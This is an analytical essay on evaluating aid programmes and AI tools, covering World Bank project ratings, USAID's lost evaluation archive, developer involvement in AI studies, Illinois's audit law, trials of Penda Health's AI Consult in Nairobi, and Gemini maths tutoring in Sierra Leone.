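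A plan's distance from the average is also a doubtful measure of adaptation, since a confused plan can be as unusual as a tailored one. Goldemberg and colleagues acknowledge that able staff may both write more specific plans and run better projects, in which case the plans themselves might make no difference. They warn that adding the names of local programmes to a document will not improve health.

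The most serious weakness is that the residual is measured at the country level. Two energy projects that end in the same country in the same year get the same score, even if one collapsed. If one was in the training data and the other in the test data, a model could predict the second project's score by recognising the country from the text. The study therefore gives good reason not to treat ratings as measures of impact, but much weaker evidence that adaptation causes success.

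Ratings and national results diverged most for large loans to countries with weak institutions. Goldemberg and colleagues suspect that staff game the ratings of these loans. It's also possible that the projects met their objectives while the rest of the sector deteriorated.

### Why advocates may prefer not to know

Ratings require staff to write something down, but a rigorous evaluation is usually optional. *It pays to be ignorant* (Pritchett, 2002) argues that the people who most want a programme to succeed have reason to avoid rigorous evaluation. Lant Pritchett, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, modelled "advocates" who need political support for a programme's budget. They could lose that support if the programme's impact were credibly estimated.

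The pregnancy helpline illustrates this, again with invented numbers. A charity wants parliament to fund the helpline nationwide. Of 100 members, 40 will vote for it if it raises timely care by at least 1 percentage point, 30 want at least 5 points, and 30 will always vote against. The charity says the effect is 8 points. The members who want at least 5 points believe this, so the helpline wins with 70 votes.

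The charity is privately sure that the helpline does some good, but it sees only a 40% chance that the effect reaches 5 points. A trial would therefore replace a certain win with a 60% chance of getting only 40 votes and losing. Even an honest charity that cares about pregnant women might decide against the trial. But suppose the 30 members in the middle refuse to fund anything untested. The charity would then get 40 votes and lose without a trial, but have a 40% chance of winning with one. Funders can therefore give a charity a reason to run a trial by refusing to take its claims on trust.

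The model fits the Millennium Villages, whose leaders called the project a solution to extreme poverty before anyone had measured its impact. But it isn't the only explanation for the shortage of evaluations. Savedoff and colleagues pointed out that managers have little reason to pay for studies that mostly help other people, even if nobody fears the result. The growth in impact evaluations since 2000 shows that the incentives can change. Pritchett does not see trials as the solution. According to Oxfam, he regards the emphasis on them as a failing of "thin accountability", although he wants agencies to move from counting inputs to judging performance.

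### How targets distort aid work

Demanding more measurement can also distort which work gets funded. In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, wrote that American aid suffered from "Obsessive Measurement Disorder". He argued that auditors and budget officials had pushed the agency towards work that produces numbers quickly, such as vaccinations, and away from building institutions. Health programmes grew from about 6% of the American foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8% in 2009, or 4% excluding Afghanistan and Iraq.

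These budget shares do not prove that measurement caused the shift. Natsios also notes that health programmes are popular and have no organised opponents. Money for malaria or HIV is hard to call a distortion if it saved many lives. Defenders of almost any programme could use his broader principle, that the most transformational programmes are the least measurable, to avoid scrutiny.

In his best example, USAID's health staff told him in late 2001 that a network of clinics in Afghanistan would need at least six or seven years to show measurable results. By 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26%. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of that decline the clinics caused, but a two-year target would have made them look like a failure. The example also suggests that evaluators can measure institution-building if they are willing to wait several years.

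Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), reached a more balanced view after reviewing 44 of its own reports. ICAI's *DFID’s approach to delivering impact* (2015) found that results targets had made DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, more disciplined and accountable, but had also shifted attention to the quantity of results over their quality and to short-term savings over lasting impact. ICAI recommended that DFID look beyond numerical indicators and find ways to record successes such as stronger institutions, a recommendation that DFID (2015) accepted only in part.

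An AI company could make the same mistake with daily users or minutes of tutoring. A target for messages sent, for example, would reward an AI tutor for prolonging a conversation with a pupil who already understood the lesson.

### Unused reports and the case for self-evaluation

The World Bank spends millions of dollars a year on completion reports, but *Learning from Evaluation*, by the bank's Independent Evaluation Group, calls the resulting organisational learning "disappointing". Staff relied more on what they and their colleagues remembered than on written lessons, many of which were too general to use. USAID had a similar problem. Lindsey Moore, a former USAID economist, describes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review having to design a regional trade programme in a hurry after $100 million for Pakistan was suddenly reassigned. USAID's archive contained lessons from earlier trade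 projects, but Moore could not find them in time.

The argument against taking evaluation away from staff altogether is that project staff know things an outsider will miss, such as which official blocked a reform or which part of a project worked while the rest failed. A desk reviewer sees mainly what staff chose to report. Many Bank staff considered IEG rigid, especially about hard-to-measure aims such as social cohesion, and some thought good projects received unfairly low grades.

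*Self-Evaluation and Learning*, a 2016 study led by Rasmus Heltberg, argues that teams need "safe spaces", shielded from public scrutiny, where they can discuss what went wrong. It also calls for more evaluations that teams commission to answer their own questions. The Bank's impact evaluations were voluntary, and staff valued them more than the compulsory reports. Staff may also write down more than the ratings convey. In the published version of their study, Goldemberg and colleagues find suggestive signs that the text of completed-project reviews predicts national results, even though the ratings do not.

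Self-evaluation helps an agency learn how to improve a programme, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether to keep paying for it. Someone who may lose money or promotion by admitting failure should not be the only judge of success. An agency can evaluate for both purposes, provided that what staff admit in private doesn't determine their grade.

### The loss of USAID's archive

Outsiders can check old evaluations only if the reports remain available. USAID kept its reports in a public online database, the Development Experience Clearinghouse. RealKM's *KM in international development* (2025) reported in February that the government had taken the database offline. USAID closed that July.

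Moore puts the archive at more than 100,000 evaluations, but that figure probably includes other kinds of documents. I4DI's *Announcing DECfinder* describes a free search site that restores over 110,000 documents from the archive, including project designs and strategic plans as well as evaluations. A larger volunteer effort, the USAID Knowledge Rescue, has recovered more than 270,000 digital files and recorded 100 interviews with departing staff, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). These collections overlap, so their totals can't be added.

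One smaller collection survived because Ketevan Gallagher, a high-school student, happened to have downloaded over 4,000 evaluations for a machine-learning project, according to AidData's *Before reimagining development data, remember what we've learned*. AidData, a research lab at the university William & Mary, published the collection in July 2026 as *AidData 2000-2024 Archive of USAID DEC Evaluation Reports Dataset, Version 1.0* (Custer and Gallagher, 2026). It contains about 4,500 documents, mostly evaluations from 2000 to 2023.

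Researchers need the data behind a report to check its conclusions. AFLEARN's *Rescued USAID Education Data* (2025) announced the recovery of more than 2,500 files, now in a public repository, from 109 education projects in 43 countries.

Moore's company, DevelopMetrics, also ran an AI system over the archive before it closed. The system sorted passages by type of programme and lesson, then grouped the lessons that recurred most often. One was that coaching people at work changes their behaviour more than workshops do. This may well be true, but the count only shows how often evaluators wrote it. If most of them had no comparison group, combining their reports doesn't supply one. Moore, who founded the company, also writes that the system found ten times more relevant evidence than human analysts did. Evidence about AI often comes, as here, from people describing their own company's product.

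### Developers as evaluators of their own AI

An AI developer can influence an evaluation by paying for it, designing it, co-writing it or deciding who sees the data. OpenAI took part in the first Nairobi study of an AI assistant for clinicians, discussed in the next section. It also judged ChatGPT's replies to users in distress against a standard it wrote itself. Even when outsiders run a study, the developer can choose which result to publicise. Sal Khan, for example, emphasised the most favourable estimate from Tennessee.

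Keeping developers out of evaluations would make some research impossible, because they hold the records of use, know when the model changed and can assign a new feature to users at random. Like aid staff, they also know where their product tends to fail. Which decisions developers control matters more than whether they take part, and researchers already use several safeguards to limit that control.

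One is preregistration, which the researchers in Tennessee used. Fixing the outcomes and analysis in advance makes it harder to pick out a flattering result, but only if developers register every trial, including those they later abandon. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a useless product. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%. If the company publishes only that trial, readers may find no flaw in the paper.

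Outside assessors address a different risk, that the developer will write an easy test or mark it generously. Google used an outside test provider in a tutoring trial for this reason. But even a fair assessor does not control whether pupils in the comparison group were taught equally well.

Access to data lets outsiders find errors, as it did with the Millennium Villages' claim about child deaths. Outsiders can usually test a chatbot but can't see what happened to its users. The Youth AI Safety Institute could show that alerts to parents failed on its test accounts, but only OpenAI could count how many real alerts failed. Chat logs are too private to publish, but a company could let independent researchers run an agreed analysis on the company's computers and publish the totals.

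The aid record suggests that these rules can matter as much as who does the work. The Millennium Villages Project's first evaluation had no comparison group and overstated many of the gains. The final evaluation, which Sachs also helped to write, used comparison villages and a method fixed in advance. This left people with a stake in the project less room to choose a favourable result, and the evaluation reported clear failures as well as successes. This is only one project, so to estimate how much developers' involvement inflates results for AI, researchers would need to compare many trials of similar products, some run by developers and some by independent teams.

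### What Illinois will require from 2028

Governments can also require outside scrutiny. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each year an auditor must check whether the developer meets the law's requirements for a safety framework, the published document explaining how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

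The Illinois Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident had to involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. This definition would not cover a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to 500 people in separate conversations, even if all of them died.

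The audits therefore do not cover most effects on users. An auditor will not have to find out whether pupils learn more with an AI tutor or whether a chatbot makes teenagers more distressed. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the California and New York laws also focus on the most severe harms. The Illinois audit resembles a World Bank review in that the developer writes much of the framework it is judged against.

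The rules for auditors would still suit studies of users. Under the Senate's text, neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the findings. Auditors would see unredacted documents, but the developer could require them to work on its premises and forbid them to take copies. Researchers could study chat logs on similar terms if a law or a funder made the developer give them access.

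## An AI assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

AI Consult is a program that checks a clinician's notes during a consultation and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Two studies have measured its effects, and the second followed thousands of patients to see whether they recovered. Such evidence is still scarce. Language models have matched general physicians on written tests and in simulated consultations, but fewer studies have used real patients (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*).

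Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Clinical officers may see five or six patients an hour, with every kind of complaint, and often have no specialist to ask.

### What the clinician sees

The clinician types notes into the patient's electronic record. Each time they finish one of the main fields, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the model all the notes written so far, without the patient's name. The reply usually takes less than three seconds. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell means a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but they don't have to change their decision.

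OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed signs of anaemia but whose clinician had diagnosed only tonsillitis. AI Consult pointed out the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis.

In an earlier version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 checks every visit automatically, which avoids the problem that the AI tutor in Tennessee had with pupils who seldom asked for help. Its theory of change still has several steps:

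1. The clinician examines the patient and records the findings.
2. The model spots a mistake or an omission.
3. The clinician reads the alert and changes the decision.
4. The new decision is better for the patient.
5. The patient gets the treatment and takes it.
6. The patient recovers, and would not have done so otherwise.

### The first study, with OpenAI

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, from January to April 2025. Fifty-seven clinicians had the tool. For the other 49, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have raised without showing them. The study reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its table adds up to 39,579. OpenAI's summary lists 20,859 visits with AI where the table has 20,589,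 so somebody probably swapped two digits.

OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse the results. It also selected the 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who rated the quality of care. They read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

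| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error | Implied error rate, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 | 28% and 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 | 57% and 49% |

When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance, with scores between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have created the gap between the groups.

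A more serious weakness is that the physicians rated the visits from the notes alone. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A fuller note can make the same care look better, especially in the ratings for history and examination. When OpenAI's own models rated the visits, the reduction in treatment errors was 19% to 22%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have rated notes more favorably for including details that a similar model had just prompted clinicians to add.

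The tool did little until Penda persuaded clinicians to use it. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then appointed an enthusiastic colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how they ranked in acting on alerts. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, a difference that could easily be chance, and 13% fewer afterwards. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and a management campaign.

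Eight days after each visit, Penda's staff phoned patients to ask how they were. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome recorded.

### A trial that followed patients

A randomised trial began in all 16 clinics four days after the first study ended. PATH, a global health charity, sponsored the trial, and the Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

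The trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it. They treated 9,691 patients who enrolled between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This meant coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures.

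The analysis covered the 9,347 patients who were not excluded and whom callers could reach. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, within a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult helped patients recover, but it makes it unlikely that the tool greatly harmed recovery within two weeks.

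### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds ratio suggests fewer failures. Odds are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, so the raw odds ratio is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) ≈ 1.08. The adjustment changed the estimate from an 8% increase in the odds of failure to a 23% reduction.

The lottery assigned clinicians, and those in the two groups did not see equal numbers of patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. Suppose that some clinics have sicker patients, and that these clinics happen to supply more of the AI group. With invented numbers for two clinics:

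| | Treatment failures with AI | Treatment failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 49 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 35 of 2,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Something similar probably happened in Nairobi. The main analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so the adjusted ratio is a fairer comparison than the raw rates, though it depends more on a statistical model. If the researchers had held a separate lottery within each clinic, as Penda did for the first study, the adjusted and raw figures would probably have been closer.

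The estimates favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so these 14 estimates are weaker support than 14 independent results would be.

### From the alert to the prescription

The trial also collected data on the middle of the chain, which aid evaluators often neglect.

| Step | What the trial found |
|---|---|
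| The alert is sound | The panel rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate |
| The clinician acts on it | Followed in full 20% of the time, in part 57%, not at all 23% |
| The notes contain a better diagnosis and plan | Odds of a better rating 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan |
| Patients with a fever are correctly given or refused antibiotics | 42% with AI, 46% without; no detectable difference |
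| Adults get a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% with AI, 5.5% without; no detectable difference |
| Malnourished children get a referral to a nutritionist | 34% with AI, 29% without; no detectable difference |

The ratings of diagnoses and plans, which cover 2,000 visits, were substantially better in the AI group. If 50% of plans in the comparison group were rated good, 71% higher odds would put the AI group at about 63%. The raters were Kenyan physicians whom OpenAI had not chosen, so the result strengthens the first study's main finding, although these raters were also working from notes.

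Evidence on what clinicians did for particular conditions is much less encouraging. For fever and malnutrition, the samples of 120 to 170 patients per group were too small to reveal much. For high blood pressure, with about 2,800 adults per group, the interval around the odds ratio runs from 0.67 to 1.08, which makes more than a small increase in diagnoses unlikely. Physicians preferred the AI group's plans as a whole, but the specific decisions that the researchers checked did not measurably change. The evidence for a benefit therefore becomes weak at the clinicians' decisions, two steps before recovery. The trial's outcomes did not include the next step, whether patients took their medicines.

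### Why recovery rates hardly changed

AI Consult may have no effect on recovery, which is consistent with the confidence interval. But the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The trial had only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting that drop, after accounting for similarities between patients of the same clinician.

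A halving was always unlikely, because most of these patients get better whatever the clinician does. The physicians in the first study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, yet only 4.3% of the patients whom Penda reached were still unwell eight days later, so most of the errors can't have affected short-term recovery. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common illnesses go away on their own, so even much better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

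Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's care was already too good to improve much. Penda audits its clinicians, and an earlier system of automatic reminders had raised compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%, according to Korom and colleagues. The high error rates in the first study count against this explanation, at least for the quality of decisions. A clinic without Penda's audits might have more to gain, but it might also lack the managers who got clinicians to act on the alerts.

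A 14-day follow-up is too short to show the benefit of some of the most valuable corrections. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. An alert about his heart rate led the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Two weeks after the visit, a child like this might have looked well with or without the alert. But for high blood pressure, a longer follow-up would probably not have shown a benefit, because clinicians with AI Consult diagnosed no more cases and started no more patients on treatment than clinicians without it.

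The last explanation is that clinicians did not follow enough of the advice. The panel judged 72% of their responses to red alerts unjustified. The trial offered no extra incentives for using the tool, so it measured ordinary use, and the first study suggests that coaching can change how clinicians use it. Comparing patients whose clinicians followed the alerts with those whose clinicians ignored them would not show whether this explanation is right, because careful clinicians may get better results anyway. Assigning the coaching at random would be a fairer test.

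The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. Clinicians in the two groups shared buildings and could swap ideas. Some of the comparison group had probably used the tool in the first study, since the trial's entry rules did not exclude them. If they had learned from it, the trial would understate its effect.

A small benefit that the trial could not detect seems at least as plausible as no benefit, because treatment plans were better and the adjusted estimate favored the assistant. But specific prescriptions and diagnoses did not change, which is a reason not to assume there was a benefit.

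### Costs and safety

The model cost four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI Consult (interval 4 to 25 cents), apparently because clinicians chose cheaper drugs. Agweyu and colleagues point out that this saving exceeds the cost of the model. But they had not planned the analysis in advance, and neither figure includes the record system, the coaching or the clinicians' time. In the first study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, a difference that would cut the number of patients a clinician can see by about a fifth. But in the trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

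At four cents per patient in model fees, even a small benefit would be good value. Checking 1,000 patients costs $40, so if AI Consult prevents five treatment failures among them, each costs $8 to prevent. Penda has already paid for the record system, so it can reasonably keep the tool while the evidence is uncertain. A health ministry that would first have to buy computers and train staff needs better evidence.

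The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and the reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. These numbers are too small to rule out rare harms. In the first study, better use of AI Consult might have prevented one death in each group. One of these patients was a baby with low oxygen levels whose clinician may never have seen the red alerts, because the software did not yet display them reliably.

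Harmful advice can also end up in patients' notes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the earlier, click-to-ask version. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 such recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, the advice completely removed a risk from the clinician's first draft. Penda's own audit of 100 answers from that version had found no harmful ones. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the physicians probably applied a stricter standard.

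### Why nobody ran a larger trial

During the trial, PATH asked two independent academics how many patients it would take to also study serious events such as hospital admission and death. They estimated from simulations that it would take more than 100,000. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers and their partners decided this was too expensive and did not extend the trial. Recruiting that many people at the original trial's pace would take more than three years, and Penda would probably have replaced the model by then.

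Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it might seem able to supply the patients in a few months. But it has only about 100 clinical officers, and patients of the same clinician resemble one another. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, the number by which they divide the sample to find out how many independent patients it is worth:

design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation between patients of the same clinician

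The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of about 0.0056 between the outcomes of patients who see the same clinician. The trial's 9,347 patients were therefore equivalent to about 6,200 independent ones. If the same 103 clinicians treated 139,000 patients, or about 1,350 each, the design effect would be 8.6 and the sample would be equivalent to about 16,000 independent patients, which is only 2.6 times as much information from 15 times as many patients. At 90 patients each, 139,000 patients would require about 1,500 clinicians, so other clinic networks or the government would have to take part. Their participation would also test whether the results hold outside Penda.

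Switching the tool on and off for each clinician would reduce the number of clinicians needed, since each would serve as their own comparison. Agweyu and colleagues rejected this design because clinicians might carry what they learned in one period into the next.

### Which outcome suits a general-purpose tool

A bednet is meant to prevent malaria, so an evaluator knows what to count. AI Consult, by contrast, may catch a missed pregnancy test in one visit and an unnecessary antibiotic in the next. Agweyu and colleagues leave open which main outcome would suit such a tool. A measure for one disease covers only a few of the patients the tool might help, and deaths and hospital admissions are too rare to serve as the main outcome.

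Treatment failure covers everyone, but it combines events of very different importance. It could also count the results of good care as failure. The raters in the first study found that clinicians with AI Consult more often remembered to give patients advice and a follow-up plan. If more patients come back because a clinician told them to return if still unwell, recorded failures rise.

Patients' choices can be just as misleading. In the first study, 12.3% of patients who got only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who got inappropriate ones. Some may have gone to another clinic because the first had correctly refused them an antibiotic. A company that judged its tool by whether patients stayed could therefore reward inappropriate prescribing.

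Ratings of errors are much more sensitive, but they can also mislead if every error counts equally. Suppose one AI tool prevents 60 minor errors per 1,000 visits, each with a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and another prevents two dangerous errors per 1,000 visits, each with a 10% chance. The second tool prevents more serious harms (an expected 2 × 0.10 = 0.2, compared with 60 × 0.001 = 0.06), even though it prevents far fewer errors. An evaluator could choose in advance a set of decisions that medical research has already linked to patients' health, and weight each mistake by the harm it is likely to cause. The result would still be a forecast of patient benefit, and its accuracy would depend on the weights. But it could be available while the model was still in use, and it would not reward longer notes.

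### Whether clinicians keep their skills

Evaluators use the DAC's sustainability criterion to judge whether benefits will last. If clinicians come to rely on AI, they may do worse than they did before they had it when the connection fails or the supplier raises its price.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. In examinations without it, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after, a drop of 6.0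 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is a before-and-after comparison, like the first evaluation of the Millennium Villages, so something else may have changed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. A review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

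A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This excludes a fall as large as the Polish one (0.69), although the two studies counted different growths. Less experienced doctors found more growths while they used AI, but showed no lasting gain.

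Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. If so, a sudden outage would be a greater risk to a clinic than giving up AI for good.

There are signs that clinicians learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. The clinicians with AI Consult may have become better clinicians, or just better at writing notes that don't trigger red alerts. Penda could find out by using its shadow mode to hide the alerts from a randomly chosen group of regular users for a few weeks. Physicians could then examine some of the same patients and compare their diagnoses with the clinicians'.

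## Trials of AI tutors and an AI business adviser

Clinicians can keep using AI Consult while their clinic pays for it, but pupils will later have to do without an AI tutor what they learned with it, so a trial of a tutor should test them without it. Results of such trials have ranged from a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation to a loss of more than a third. A trial of an AI adviser for Kenyan business owners found an average effect near zero, with gains for stronger firms offsetting losses for weaker ones.

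### Gemini in Sierra Leone's maths lessons

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, from October to December 2025. The trial covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 classes. Within each school and grade, a lottery assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and gives hints. The other half had ordinary maths lessons. All the teachers attended the same one-day training before the lottery, and many taught both kinds of class.

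For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons, a planned total of 12 hours. They introduced the topic and wrote the opening prompts. Pupils worked in pairs on one tablet or computer, with one typing and the other taking notes. The class then discussed what it had learned. Google and its partner Fab AI, which led the evaluation, hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and administer the tests. It scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

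| Estimate | Effect on maths scores in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All pupils in Gemini classes, adjusted for starting scores | 0.258 (0.027 to 0.488) |
| The same, without the adjustment | 0.216 (−0.05 to 0.48) |
| Pupils who reached 12 hours | 0.380 (0.040 to 0.719) |
| Pupils 1 SD above average in maths at the start | 0.45 |
| Pupils 1 SD below average in maths at the start | 0.06 |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.01) |
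| Grade 8 | 0.35 |

The main result, 0.258 SD, would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. About 92% of the pupils who took the first test also took the last one, so dropout is a much smaller problem than in the Benin City pilot. The adjustment raises the estimate because the Gemini classes had started slightly behind.

The trial was only just large enough for an effect of the size it estimated, 0.258 SD. Before it began, Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025), in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, registered 0.257 SD as the smallest effect it could reliably detect. An estimate had to exceed about 0.23 SD to be statistically significant, so if the true effect were 0.10 SD, any significant gain would have been more than double that. The estimate may still be right, but a second trial could easily find a smaller effect.

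The figure for the 69% of pupils who reached 12 hours is probably too high. Dividing the main effect by that share (0.258 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.37) assumes that a pupil who stopped at 11 hours gained nothing. The result also includes whatever pupils learned after 12 hours, and the average class used Gemini for about 15 hours. Google's other estimate, 0.016 SD per hour, implies a gain of about 0.19 SD from 12 hours (12 × 0.016).

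Stronger pupils gained more, and Google acknowledges that this would widen the gap between pupils. It suspects that poor reading is one barrier, although the effect did not vary detectably with pupils' reading scores. The report's appendix shows that the whole benefit came from grade 8, while grade 7 did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. The loss in grade 7 may be chance, because only 16 of the classes were in that grade and standard errors based on so few classes are often too small. It is still relevant to a ministry deciding where to start.

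### What the Sierra Leone trial compared

Both groups of classes had the same hours of maths, so extra lessons cannot explain the gain, though they might explain the one in Benin City. But the Gemini classes also got computers, worked in pairs and followed a set lesson format. Monitors in each school watched for teachers using that format in the other classes and treated any such use as contamination. The trial therefore compared ordinary lessons with lessons that combined Gemini and a new way of teaching. Google describes the intervention as an integrated approach in which the teachers mattered as much as the software.

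Google argues that any spillover between classes would have made the effect look smaller, which is true if teachers carried over better explanations they had learned from Gemini. But a teacher who taught classes with and without Gemini might have spent more time preparing the Gemini lessons and less on the others, which would exaggerate the effect. Teachers reported that pupils in the classes without Gemini were pressing them for access.

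In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google DeepMind contrasts the 69% who reached the target with the 5% typical of voluntary educational software. The comparison is misleading, because these pupils used Gemini in compulsory lessons and Google calculated their hours from attendance records. The chat logs are better evidence that the pupils took part. They exchanged 113,344 messages with Gemini, and another Gemini model classified 97% of these as part of conversations about the maths curriculum.

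Google replaced the model during the trial, so pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for about six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. The researchers allowed this because schools would normally receive such updates, and they wanted practical evidence on the service rather than on one generation of the model. That is sensible for a school that will use whatever version is current, but it means the trial cannot show whether the newer model taught better. The next section discusses evaluation playbooks that include some methods for this problem.

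### Converting an effect into years of learning

Google translates 0.258 SD into 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning, which sounds extraordinary for an eight-week programme. The conversion divides the effect by how much pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically learn in a year:

years of learning = effect in SD ÷ typical yearly gain in SD

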